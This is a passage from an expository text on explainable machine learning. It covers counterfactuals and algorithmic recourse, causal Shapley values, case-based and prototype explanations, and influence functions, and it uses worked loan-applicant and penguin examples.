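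The choice of distance matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. With an ordinary squared distance, the search proposed earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, and treated race as a number that could be 0.3. With the better distance and race limited to its two recorded values, the results were readable. For example, one black student's predicted grade would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white.

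This shows that the network's predictions depend on race. The counterfactuals for white students came from the same network but did not include race, so an auditor can't conclude that a model ignores race just because one explanation leaves it out.

Most decisions have several counterfactuals. For applicant 000, the closest is gaining a guarantor, so a bank that reports only the closest would not mention that changing income and debt could also work. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals. For images, the closest counterfactual is often useless because a change too faint for people to see can alter the label. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) starts instead from the sufficient and complete sets of pixels that ReX finds.

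### From explanation to advice

A counterfactual explanation is a true statement about the model, but people naturally read it as advice. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats inputs as independent. They argue this is reasonable for someone checking her data for errors, and that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that counterfactual advice can overstate the change a person needs to make. Recourse means an action that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Suppose a bank requires salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. Her counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise of only $10,000 would add $3,000 to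 her savings and bring her to the threshold.

The opposite error is also possible. A farming model might predict a better yield if a rice paddy were higher up. But moving the paddy uphill would also make it colder, so the yield may not improve.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest intervention in a structural causal model of the world. They predict its effect on one person in three steps, shown here for applicant 000 with the equation x2 = max(x1, u):

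1. Work out the background variables from what is known about her. She has no steady income and her debt is not low, so u is 0.
2. Intervene by setting x1 to 1.
3. Recalculate the rest. Now x2 = max(1, 0) = 1 and x3 is still 0, which makes her applicant 110, and the network approves her.

If the inputs are treated as independent, the applicant has to change both her income and her debt to get approved through income. If a steady income also lowers her debt, she only has to change her income. Finding a guarantor is also a single change, but she may not know anyone willing.

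Inputs also differ in how they can change. Karimi and colleagues distinguish inputs a person can act on, such as savings, from those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score, and those that never change, such as race. Using German credit data, they calculated that advice based on ordinary counterfactuals would require 39% more effort on average from 50 refused applicants than advice based on causal equations for one type of model, and 65% more for another. They estimated the equations from the same data, so these figures depend on the equations being right.

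### When nobody knows the equations

The equation x2 = max(x1, u) can't be right for everyone, because it implies that everybody with a steady income has low debt, and applicant 100 has a steady income without low debt. A steady income must lower debt for some people and not for others. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) proves that nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, however much data they have, unless the changed inputs affect no others.

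Suppose an experiment gives steady jobs to people chosen at random. Of those with jobs, 80% end up with low debt, compared with 20% of those without. If a job never raises anyone's debt, then 20% of people have low debt either way, 60% have it only with a job, and 20% never have it. Applicant 000 belongs to one of the last two groups, so the probability that a job would get her the loan is 60/80, or 75%. But a job could also raise some people's debt, by making it easier for them to borrow. If it did so for 20% of people, the same results would mean that a job lowers debt for everyone in her position, and the probability would be 100%. A larger experiment could not narrow this range of 75% to 100%, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the job.

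Banks rarely have experimental data, and in their records the gap between 80% and 20% might come from a hidden common cause, such as a wealthy family that finds its children jobs and also pays off their debts. Getting a job would then do little to help someone without such a family repay a debt. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that researchers may learn the causal model from data by assuming no hidden common causes, which can be unrealistic. According to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), even methods that offer recourse with high probability rather than certainty made this assumption.

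A hidden common cause can also mislead someone who is asking only about the model, if all they have is a log of past decisions. If applicants with low debt tend to have guarantors, low debt will look more influential than it is. Someone who can query the network avoids this by changing the debt and keeping the guarantor fixed.

The direction of the arrows may also be in dispute. Steady wages may lower debt, or heavy debts may make it hard to keep a job, and both explanations can fit the same records. If wages lower debt, applicant 000 should find a job, because clearing her debts alone would leave her as 010, still refused. If debts prevent steady work, she should clear her debts, because a job alone would leave her as 100, also refused. Doing both works in either case but requires more of her.

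In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) give a similar mortgage example with savings and debt. Their method searches for the easiest action that works under every graph that fits the data. Sometimes no such action exists, so they also tried requiring success under only a share of the graphs. In a simulation with 20 variables, the looser requirement raised the number of people who received a recommendation from 341 to 436 out of 1,000, but the number whose recommendation worked fell from 251 to 184. The success rate dropped from 74% to 42%, which makes the looser requirement a poor choice if people spend a year acting on the advice. Even the strict version failed for about a quarter of the people it advised, because the estimated equations can be wrong even when an action works under every graph.

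### Shapley values that follow the arrows

Shapley values can also account for a causal graph. In 2020, Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values, which calculate v(S), the average output with the inputs in S known, by intervening on those inputs and letting the effects spread through the graph. At about the same time, Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders of the inputs in which causes come before their effects.

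Among applicants without a guarantor, half have a steady income. Of those with a steady income, 80% have low debt, compared with 20% of those without, and income is the only cause of this difference. The network approves 40% of the group. Applicant 110 is approved, so her output is 1, which is 0.6 above the group's average, and this 0.6 is divided between her income and her debt.

| Method | Steady income | Low debt |
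|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values, other inputs drawn independently | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Causal | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Asymmetric | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The ordinary method fixes her income and draws her debt from the whole group, half of whom have low debt, which gives an approval rate of 50%. The causal method sets her income and lets her debt change in response, which gives 80%, so it credits income with its effect on debt as well. The asymmetric method considers only one order, income and then debt. Income raises the rate from 40% to 80%, and low debt raises it from 80% to 100%.

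The right method depends on whether the question is about the model or the world. In 2019, Dominik Janzing and colleagues argued that drawing the other inputs independently is the correct causal calculation for a question about the model, because the inputs do not affect one another inside it. Suppose a model approves everyone with low debt and does not use income. The ordinary method gives an approved applicant's steady income a score of 0, while the causal method gives it 0.15 because the income helped to lower her debt. The causal score would mislead a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses, but an auditor might find it useful if the upstream variable were sex or race. Both new methods depend on the graph, so any mistake in it carries over to their results.

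### Editing one idea in a text

In a text, the interesting causes are usually concepts rather than single words. A restaurant review has no separate input for food quality that an analyst could remove, and masking the word "delicious" leaves a damaged sentence. For CEBaB, a benchmark that Eldar Abraham, Karel D'Oosterlinck and colleagues published in 2022, people rewrote short reviews, changing what each said about the food, service, noise or ambience and trying to leave the rest unchanged. The difference between a model's ratings of the original and the rewrite estimates the effect of the changed concept on the rating.

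Researchers can test an explanation method by using it to predict how much a change from good to bad food should move the rating, then comparing that prediction with the actual change for the rewritten review. In the first comparison, simple baselines did about as well as, or better than, several more elaborate methods.

Having people rewrite texts is expensive, so Yair Gat and colleagues tried two alternatives in 2023. They had a language model write the edited texts, and they searched existing texts for one that matched the original in everything but the chosen concept. The generated edits gave more accurate estimates, but matching was much faster once the system was set up.

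Katie Matton and colleagues later used such edits to check language models' explanations of their own answers. They had a second language model change one concept in a question, such as a person's social identity, and compared the effect on the answer with the reasons in the first model's explanation. Some explanations were plausible but unfaithful because they omitted a concept that had changed the answer. The test did not require access to the first model's internals.

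The method's accuracy depends on how well each edit isolates the concept being changed. Someone who rewrites a review to make the restaurant noisy may also make its ambience sound worse, and the estimate then mixes the two effects. An editing model can also introduce its own style, which the classifier may react to. One can roughly estimate this error by rewriting the text without changing any concept and measuring how much the output changes.

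## Explaining a decision by similar past cases

A loan officer who has to defend the approval of applicant 011 could point to an earlier applicant in much the same position whom the bank also approved. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe a financial consultant who reasons this way. Faced with a difficult credit decision, the consultant remembers a company that was in similar trouble and recommends a refusal. They divide the process into four steps:

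1. Retrieve the most similar past case or cases.
2. Reuse the old solution, either by copying it or by adapting it to the new case.
3. Revise the solution after trying it out or asking an expert, and repair it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever may help with later problems, including the reasons for a failure.

Each solved case joins the store, so the fourth step leads back to the first.

When past cases are used to explain another model's decision, usually only the retrieval step of case-based reasoning is needed, because the model has already decided and there is no solution to reuse or revise. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) therefore places such explanations closer to justification, which gives evidence that an answer is good, than to transparency, which shows how the system reached it.

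In *A Practical Exploration of the Convergence of Case-Based Reasoning*, Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2024) recommend regularly removing obsolete cases from the store and adding new ones. For example, if the bank replaces its model, the stored decisions no longer show how the current model decides.

The explainer also has to choose which result to report for each past case. The bank's approval of a similar applicant is evidence that the model is consistent, while evidence that the approval was sensible comes from that applicant repaying the loan. The loan officer asked how the case most like application 110 turned out, so answering requires a file that records repayments.

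### Choosing what counts as close

Aamodt and Plaza also describe a doctor who is reminded of a patient from two weeks earlier. The reminder helps if similar symptoms prompted it, but not if hair colour did. A program needs a similarity metric to make this distinction, and the metric largely determines the explanation.

Suppose the bank has four earlier applicants on file. The query is applicant 011, who has low debt and a guarantor but no steady income. The hidden activations for this applicant are h1 = 0 and h2 = 1.

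| Stored applicant | Decision | Inputs that differ from 011 | h1, h2 | Distance between activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | approved | 2 | 1, 0 | 1.41 |
| 010 | refused | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 001 | approved | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 100 | refused | 3 | 0, 0 | 1 |

Counting the differing inputs gives a tie between 010 and 001, which the bank decided differently. An officer who happened to pick 010 would be explaining an approval with a refusal. The distance between hidden activations is

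√[(h1 − h1′)² + (h2 − h2′)²]

and it picks 001, at distance 0. Applicants 011 and 001 differ only in their debt, which makes no difference to this network when the applicant has no steady income.

Feature weights can also break the tie by keeping the original inputs but making some differences count for more. One scheme, called sensitivity, weights each input by how much the network's output changes when that input is set to zero, averaged over a set of cases. Over all eight possible applicants, this gives income and debt a weight of 0.25 each and the guarantor 0.5. Applicant 001 is then at distance 0.25 from the query and 010 at distance 0.5. But if the explainer averages over only the four applicants on file, all three weights are 0.25 and the tie returns.

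Sensitivity weights are global (the same for every query), while local weights depend on the query. One method takes local weights from the coefficients of a local linear formula like LIME's. For 011 and the three applicants who differ from her in one input, the formula that fits exactly is x3, so only the guarantor gets any weight.

A metric may also depend little on the model. To check this, researchers replace the network's trained weights with random ones and see whether the metric still rates the same cases as closest. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) applied this test to many metrics. Distances between raw inputs fail because they don't involve the model. Some distances between hidden activations also failed on two of the data sets, where the rankings before and after randomisation had a correlation above 0.7.

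The study also tested whether the closest case belonged to the right class and subclass. The only metric that met all the requirements was the cosine between two cases' gradients, which measures whether training on them would push the network's weights in the same direction. Metrics that used the gradients' lengths as well as their directions did poorly, presumably because they rated a few cases with very large gradients as close to every other case.

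### Twin systems

Keane and Kenny use the term "twin system" for a neural network paired with a case-based explainer. Both parts work from the same data, and the explainer uses weights from the network to retrieve similar cases. In their example, a network predicts house prices. If location affects its predictions most, the explainer looks for houses in similar locations and shows their prices. Their survey found 21 such systems, the earliest from 1999.

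They say success requires a reasonably accurate network, weights that reflect what the network computes, and a user who knows enough about the subject to see how the retrieved cases relate to the query.

*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019), by the same two researchers, compares ways of setting the weights. Their method, COLE, compares cases by the contributions of their inputs (each input's attribution score for that case) instead of by the inputs themselves. In the loan network, measured against applicant 000, the contributions of the three inputs are (0, 0, 1) for both 011 and 001, (0.5, 0.5, 0) for 110, and all zero for the two refused applicants. So for 011, COLE also retrieves 001 at distance 0.

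To test fidelity, they predicted each test case's label from the retrieved cases and counted how often the prediction matched the network's. They first removed the training cases that the network had misclassified, so that the remaining labels matched its answers. Across seven tabular data sets, predictions based on unweighted distance matched the network's on 91.1% of test cases. The global weights averaged between 94.4% and 95.4%, and the best version of COLE reached 99.0%. For image classifiers, distance between hidden activations averaged 84.9% and COLE 99.6%. Keeping the misclassified cases lowered agreement but barely changed the ranking of the methods.

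The same test is easy to run on the four possible applicants missing from the loan file: 000, 011, 101 and 111. Counting differing inputs gives a clear answer only for 111, because the other three are equally close to approved and refused cases. Distance between hidden activations gives the network's decision for all four.

COLE's high scores partly result from its design. A case's contributions, like other attribution scores, add up to a difference in the network's output, so they contain a good deal of information about its answer. For tasks with several classes, COLE also computes contributions towards the class the network has already chosen. High agreement therefore shows that the twin groups cases by the network's answers. A good explanation requires this grouping, but high agreement is little evidence that the twin retrieves the most informative case from the right group. The researchers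 said they were not testing how useful the cases were to users.

In one of their examples, similar cases do seem to help explain a mistake. The network read a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the three closest training images were zeros that looked rather like sixes.

### Which case to show

The nearest case is not always the most useful one. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) distinguish it from counterfactual and semi-factual cases. A counterfactual case is the closest one that the model decided differently, which older work calls the nearest unlike neighbour. A semi-factual case is the farthest one that the model decided the same way, and it supports explanations that begin with "even if".

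Measured by the number of differing inputs, the refused case closest to applicant 011 is 010, who lacks only the guarantor. The officer can see from this that the approval depended on the guarantor. Distance between hidden activations is less helpful here. Both 010 and 100 have hidden activations of zero, so they are equally close to 011 by this measure, even though 100 differs from 011 in every input. It may therefore be better to use one metric to find a similar case and another to find a contrasting one.

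The farthest approved case on file is 110, which makes a poor semi-factual. The network approved her for her income and low debt, so her case doesn't show how much worse off 011 could have been and still got the loan. Applicant 001 is a better choice because she resembles 011 except that her debt is not low. The officer can tell 011, "The bank would have approved you even if your debt had not been low." Lawyers call this an argument *a fortiori*, and it works only if the stored case is weaker than the query in some respect and stronger in none.

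Unlike generated counterfactuals, past cases are always realistic, because they happened. But they can only show combinations of features that are on file. For refused applicant 100, the closest approved case is 110, which suggests that she should reduce her debt. Finding a guarantor would also get her the loan, but no past case shows this, because no applicant on file has a steady income and a guarantor but not low debt.

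### When the model itself uses neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k stored cases closest to the new one and takes their majority decision. Because these cases produce the answer, showing them is a faithful explanation. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, add that examining the neighbours behind a wrong prediction can reveal an unsuitable choice of features or distance.

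In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2026, revised from 2025 work), Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues argue that this is not enough when each case has hundreds of features, because the user can't tell which features mattered. They study how hard it is to compute abductive and counterfactual explanations for these classifiers. In the table, "fast" means that a polynomial-time method exists for a fixed k, and "hard" means that none exists unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong.

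| Task | Straight-line distance | Sum of absolute differences | Number of differing yes/no inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set of facts | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| A minimal sufficient set | Fast | Fast if k = 1, hard if k is 3 or more | Fast if k = 1, hard if k is 3 or more |
| Closest counterfactual | Fast | Hard | Hard |

So the metric affects both the explanation and how hard it is to find. Hard problems may still be manageable in practice. Using solvers, with k = 1, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations in under two minutes for data sets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases. In one example, changing 13 particular pixels out of 784 would make the classifier label an image of a 4 as a 9.

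The four-applicant file can serve as such a classifier, with k = 1, distance measured by the number of inputs that differ, and ties settled in favour of approval, as in the paper. It approves all four kinds of applicant with a guarantor, so {guarantor} is an abductive explanation of its approval of 011, as it is for the loan network. Unlike the network, it also approves 000, because 000 is as close to 001, who was approved, as to the two refused applicants.

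### Similar cases and influential cases

A similar case resembles the query, while an influential case is a training example that changed the model in a way that affects its answer to the query. An influential case may not be a similar one, since the model may have learned what it needed from examples that look quite different from the query. The loan network has similar cases but no influential ones, because its weights were picked by hand, so removing every applicant from the file would not change it.

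The direct way to measure influence is to retrain the model without one example and compare the answers. This requires a separate training run for each example. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and a query z′,

influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures the model's error on an example. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe how sharply that loss curves around the trained parameters. If the influence is positive, removing z would make the model do worse on the query.

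For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which it predicts for everyone, and the loss is ½(θ − z)², where z is the true value. Trained on the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, it has θ = 4, the average. For a query whose true value is 6, the gradient is 4 − 6 = −2. The gradient for the training value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1, so the influence is 12. Dividing by the four training examples gives an estimate that removing the 10 would raise the query's loss by 3. Retraining without the 10 would lower θ to 2 and raise the loss from 2 to 8, an increase of 6. The estimate has the right sign but is half the right size, because the formula assumes a very small change to the training data and this change removes a quarter of it.

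*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews further problems that arise with neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before that. The usual mathematical fixes make the formula estimate something other than the effect of removing an example. That effect is also unstable, since retraining a network with different random choices can change it. Measuring one example at a time also misses the effects of groups. If the training data contains two copies of a record, removing either one may change almost nothing, so both can get low scores even though the model depends on having one of them.

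### Tracing a language model's answers to its training data

For a large language model, H has a row and a column for each of billions of parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. Results from 2025 were discouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues report that TrackStar, one of the main methods, was worse than BM25, a standard word-matching formula, at finding documents that state a given fact. In another study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

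However, a model did not necessarily learn a fact from a document that states it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by training a model on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents about it. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranked among its top N.

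The recall of a method called TRAK fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. The recall of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding documents that imitated the query's wording without containing the answer reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. BM25, which matches words, did well throughout, but the invented functions had unique names, which made matching easy.

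Yu and colleagues found two reasons for the failures. First, only a few tokens (words or parts of words) in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document drowns them out. Second, the usual training loss gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

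where the negative log-odds is −log[p/(1 − p)]. A token with p = 0.99 has its gradient cut to a hundredth, even if it is the one that states the fact. Switching to the negative log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one setting, a simple comparison of gradients went from 0.01 to 1.00. The changed loss also helped on an existing benchmark that checks the results by retraining. So a good part of the earlier failure came from how researchers computed influence, which they can fix.

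Sindlinger and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary training. They trained small language models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the text and once without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a certain grammatical construction or a fact about two named entities. If only the first model handled the property correctly, it must have learned to do so from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence functions identified those sentences. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property.

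Some of this indirect evidence seems to be real. In a separate 2026 study, researchers removed influential sentences that did not contain the grammatical construction in question, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of sentences at random.

Researchers still dispute how useful influence scores are in practice. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites findings that the scores can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers remove or reweight the data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples with the most influence in the past may not be the best to train on next, and that tracing is distinctively useful for explanation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces the origins of a language model's internal components instead of its answers, and checks the results by intervening on the training data. Open libraries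 such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) make these methods easier to run, but someone given a list of influential documents should still ask whether anyone confirmed it by retraining, at least on a smaller model.

### Dividing a decision among all the cases

A method from July 2026 expresses a network's decision as a sum over every training case. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, start from an economic theory in which people judge an action by how well it turned out in past cases, giving more weight to the relevant ones. They take the activations φ(x) in the network's last hidden layer and fit a linear formula that predicts how well each action turned out in each training case. The formula's score for action a is then exactly

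score(x, a) = Σ αᵢ(x) rᵢ(a), with αᵢ(x) = φ(xᵢ)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(x)

Here rᵢ(a) is the result of action a in case i. G, the sum of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training cases, corrects for how the activations vary together. For applicant 011 and the four-applicant file, α is 1 for 001 and 0 for everyone else, so the whole score comes from 001, the case selected by the hidden-activation metric.

The coefficients can also be negative. Suppose the file held only 111, with activations (1, 1), and 001, with (0, 1). Applicant 110 has activations (1, 0), which is the first pair minus the second, so 111 gets a coefficient of 1 and 001 gets −1. But −1 can't be a degree of relevance. Yan and colleagues accept the economic interpretation only if no coefficient is negative. In a task about bidding for electricity, each of the 250 inputs they checked had negative coefficients.

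The fitted formula chose the same action as the network for 95% to 99% of inputs on three tasks. Yan and colleagues also prove that the two must agree whenever the formula's highest-scoring action leads the next by more than twice the formula's largest error in reproducing the network's scores. This condition held for 80% to 96% of inputs. The inputs came from real data, but the researchers constructed the results of each action themselves.

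A short list of cases can misrepresent the sum over all training cases. For one bidding decision, the formula scored the low bid 7.99 higher than the medium one. The paper lists three cases in favour of the low bid and three against. Together, these six count against the low bid, contributing −0.70, while the other 13,426 training cases contribute 8.70. The six cases alone would not show an auditor why the network chose the low bid.

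The contributions also don't measure influence. On a simulated task, removing the ten strongest supporting cases and refitting the formula had no clearly greater effect than removing ten cases at random. The method is best understood as rewriting a fitted score, and it can't show what the network would have done with different training data.

### Bad records, missing cases and privacy

Errors in the file can ruin a case-based explanation without affecting the model. If a clerk had recorded applicant 001 as refused, the closest case to 011 would seem to show that the bank treats identical applicants differently. Yan and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by adding random errors to the recorded results. With errors a fifth as large as the normal variation in results, the formula still agreed with the network on 96% of inputs, but only 69% of the cases on either the old or new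 list of the 30 most important appeared on both. Showing several cases and checking the records behind them reduces the risk of a misleading explanation.

A retrieval program returns the nearest case even when nothing in the file is close to the query, and Poché and colleagues warn that this case may be too far away to be relevant. The explainer can set a maximum distance and report that there is no precedent when the nearest case lies beyond it. Checking the distance between the original inputs as well as between the activations also helps, because a network can give a very unusual applicant the same activations as an ordinary one.

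People may also misunderstand why two cases match, even when the match is good. Poché and colleagues imagine two objects that are both red and round. The user assumes the model matched them by colour, but it matched them by shape. Listing the inputs that contributed most to the match would prevent this mistake. Such a list is especially important because people in user studies tend to find similar cases convincing.

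Citing a past case can also compromise another customer's privacy. Telling applicant 011 about the approval of 001 reveals that another customer had no steady income, and leaving out the name may not protect someone whose circumstances are unusual. The bank could instead tell the applicant only which inputs the two cases shared, or show a prototype that represents many customers, or show an artificial case. An artificial case protects the customer, but it isn't evidence of how the bank treated anyone.

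## Networks that decide by comparing inputs with prototypes

Suppose the bank kept only three past applicants on file. It had approved 110 and 001 and refused 010. A program could compare a new applicant's hidden activations with those of the stored three and copy the decision for the closest. This program would make the same decision as the loan network for all eight kinds of applicant. The stored applicants are prototypes, which are examples that a model compares new inputs with. Naming the closest prototype is a faithful explanation of the program's decision, as it is for any nearest-neighbour classifier.

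ProtoPNet applies this idea to parts of photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, whose final version appeared in 2019, trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. An encoder, which is most of an ordinary image-recognition network, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers.
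2. The network measures the distance between every patch and every prototype. A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length, taken from a patch of a training photograph.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the similarity score of the closest patch. This is the prototype's activation.
4. For each species, it multiplies the activations by weights and adds up the results. The species with the highest total is the answer.

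If d is the distance between a patch and a prototype, their similarity is

log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when d is 0. With ε = 0.0001, for example, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a patch at distance 1 scores 0.7. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a prototype of that species' head, and the wing scored 4.4 against a prototype of its wing. Both scores raised the total for the red-bellied woodpecker.

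Training first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together, to make the network's answers correct and to give each photograph a patch close to a prototype of its own species and none close to a prototype of another. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that people can look at it. Finally, it adjusts the weights between prototypes and species, pushing those that link a prototype to a species other than its own towards zero. This makes the network rely less on reasoning such as "it is a warbler because it does not look like a gull".

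ProtoPNet is about as accurate as the same network without prototypes. Across six different encoders, its accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher.

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable by design. Its last step is a simple weighted sum, the sum depends only on similarities to prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The first two reasons follow from the architecture, but the third needs evidence, because the encoder is still a black box and the design doesn't explain why it places two patches close together.

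### One explanation, two penguins

With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, ProtoPNet computes 2,000 activations for every photograph. That is too many to read, so an explanation usually shows only the ten highest. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a shortened list can mislead, using an invented network with five prototypes and two penguin species.

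| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, image A | Activation, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For image A, the emperor's total is 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47 and the royal's is 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115. The network therefore classifies the image as a royal penguin. An explanation that shows only the most active prototype gives the royal beak as the reason.

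For image B, the royal's total is still 115, but the emperor's is 137, so the network classifies it as an emperor penguin. Yet the royal beak is still the most active prototype, with the same activation of 8. The explanation of the first decision is therefore also true of image B, which gets the opposite answer, so it can't guarantee that decision.

### Adding prototypes until the decision is certain

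Soria and colleagues' remedy is the abductive latent explanation, a list of facts that guarantee the decision. These facts are about the encoder's description of the image, such as prototype activations, rather than the input itself. The simplest version adds prototypes to the list in order of activation and stops when no rival class could win.

For image A, the list starts with the royal beak at 8. This is the highest activation, so the others must be between 0 and 8. The case most favourable to the emperor has 8 for the three prototypes that favour it and 0 for the royal crests. The emperor would then win by 216 to 120, so the royal beak alone is not enough.

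The next prototype is the emperor's neck patch, with an activation of 3. Each of the remaining three prototypes can now have an activation of at most 3, so the emperor can score at most 81, against 95 for the royal penguin. These two prototypes therefore guarantee the answer "royal penguin". Image B no longer fits the explanation, because its neck patch has an activation of 7. The neck patch is evidence for the emperor, but the explanation of a royal penguin includes it because its low activation limits how active the unlisted emperor features can be.

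These checks need no external solver. The totals are weighted sums, so the program can find a rival's best case by setting each unlisted activation separately, to its maximum if it favours the rival and its minimum otherwise. Solvers used for proofs about pixels must account for how the units inside a network switch on and off. This method doesn't need to analyse the encoder, because its guarantee covers any image that produces the listed activations. Like other abductive explanations, though, the list may include extra facts that only rule out combinations that could never occur.

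Another version uses the distances between prototypes. If a patch is at distance 2 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be between 3 and 7 from the second. This version lists pairs of patches and prototypes until the decision is certain, then tries to remove pairs one at a time. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, it needed 8.7 pairs on average. For the bird photographs of CUB200, which have a 7 × 7 grid, it needed 10,653.

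### How many prototypes a guarantee takes

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven data sets and counted how many of the most active prototypes were needed to guarantee each decision.

| Data set | All decisions | Correct decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
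| Oxford Pet | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Only MNIST averages fewer than the usual ten. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of these networks' original explanations are misleading, but the averages don't quite establish this, since a few very long lists can raise an average. Correct decisions about cars averaged only 12.3, so many of them may have needed fewer than ten.

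Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, used a less demanding test. They kept only the ten most active prototypes for each bird photograph and checked whether the network's answer stayed the same. With ProtoPNet it usually did. With ProtoPool, a later design whose species share prototypes, the answer stayed the same only 12% of the time, and only 39% of the time when 100 of the 202 prototypes were kept. Ten prototypes can therefore reproduce a decision when the others are ignored, but fail to guarantee it when the others could be almost as active as the tenth.

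Lists were longer for wrong decisions than for correct ones on all six data sets where the researchers had sampled wrong decisions. Soria and colleagues suggest using a list's length as a sign that the model is uncertain. This seems plausible, because it takes more facts to rule out the other classes when one wins narrowly. However, the gap between the two highest totals might indicate the same uncertainty with less work.

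They conclude that explanations this large are arguably not interpretable by people. They attribute the size to the networks, which need many components to guarantee a decision, and not to a flaw in their method.

Some later designs need fewer top prototypes. *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. On CUB200, the average number of top prototypes needed was 314 for a newly trained ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net was only 1.2 percentage points less accurate than ProtoPNet. It has no negative weights and most of its weights are zero, so few prototypes affect any one class. Its similarities between a patch and all the prototypes also add up to 1, so one strong match limits the others.

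PIP-Net's advantage depends on the data and the method. For pets, it needed 131 top prototypes, while ProtoPNet needed 99. PIP-Net's average fell to 30 when the method started instead from the prototypes with a non-zero weight for the predicted class.

### Patches that look alike only to the network

Even a guaranteed explanation is of little use if people can't see why a patch matches a prototype. In the three-applicant program, applicant 100 matches the stored applicant 010 exactly, because both have hidden activations of zero. But a loan officer would probably not consider them similar, since 100 has a steady income without low debt and 010 has low debt without a steady income.

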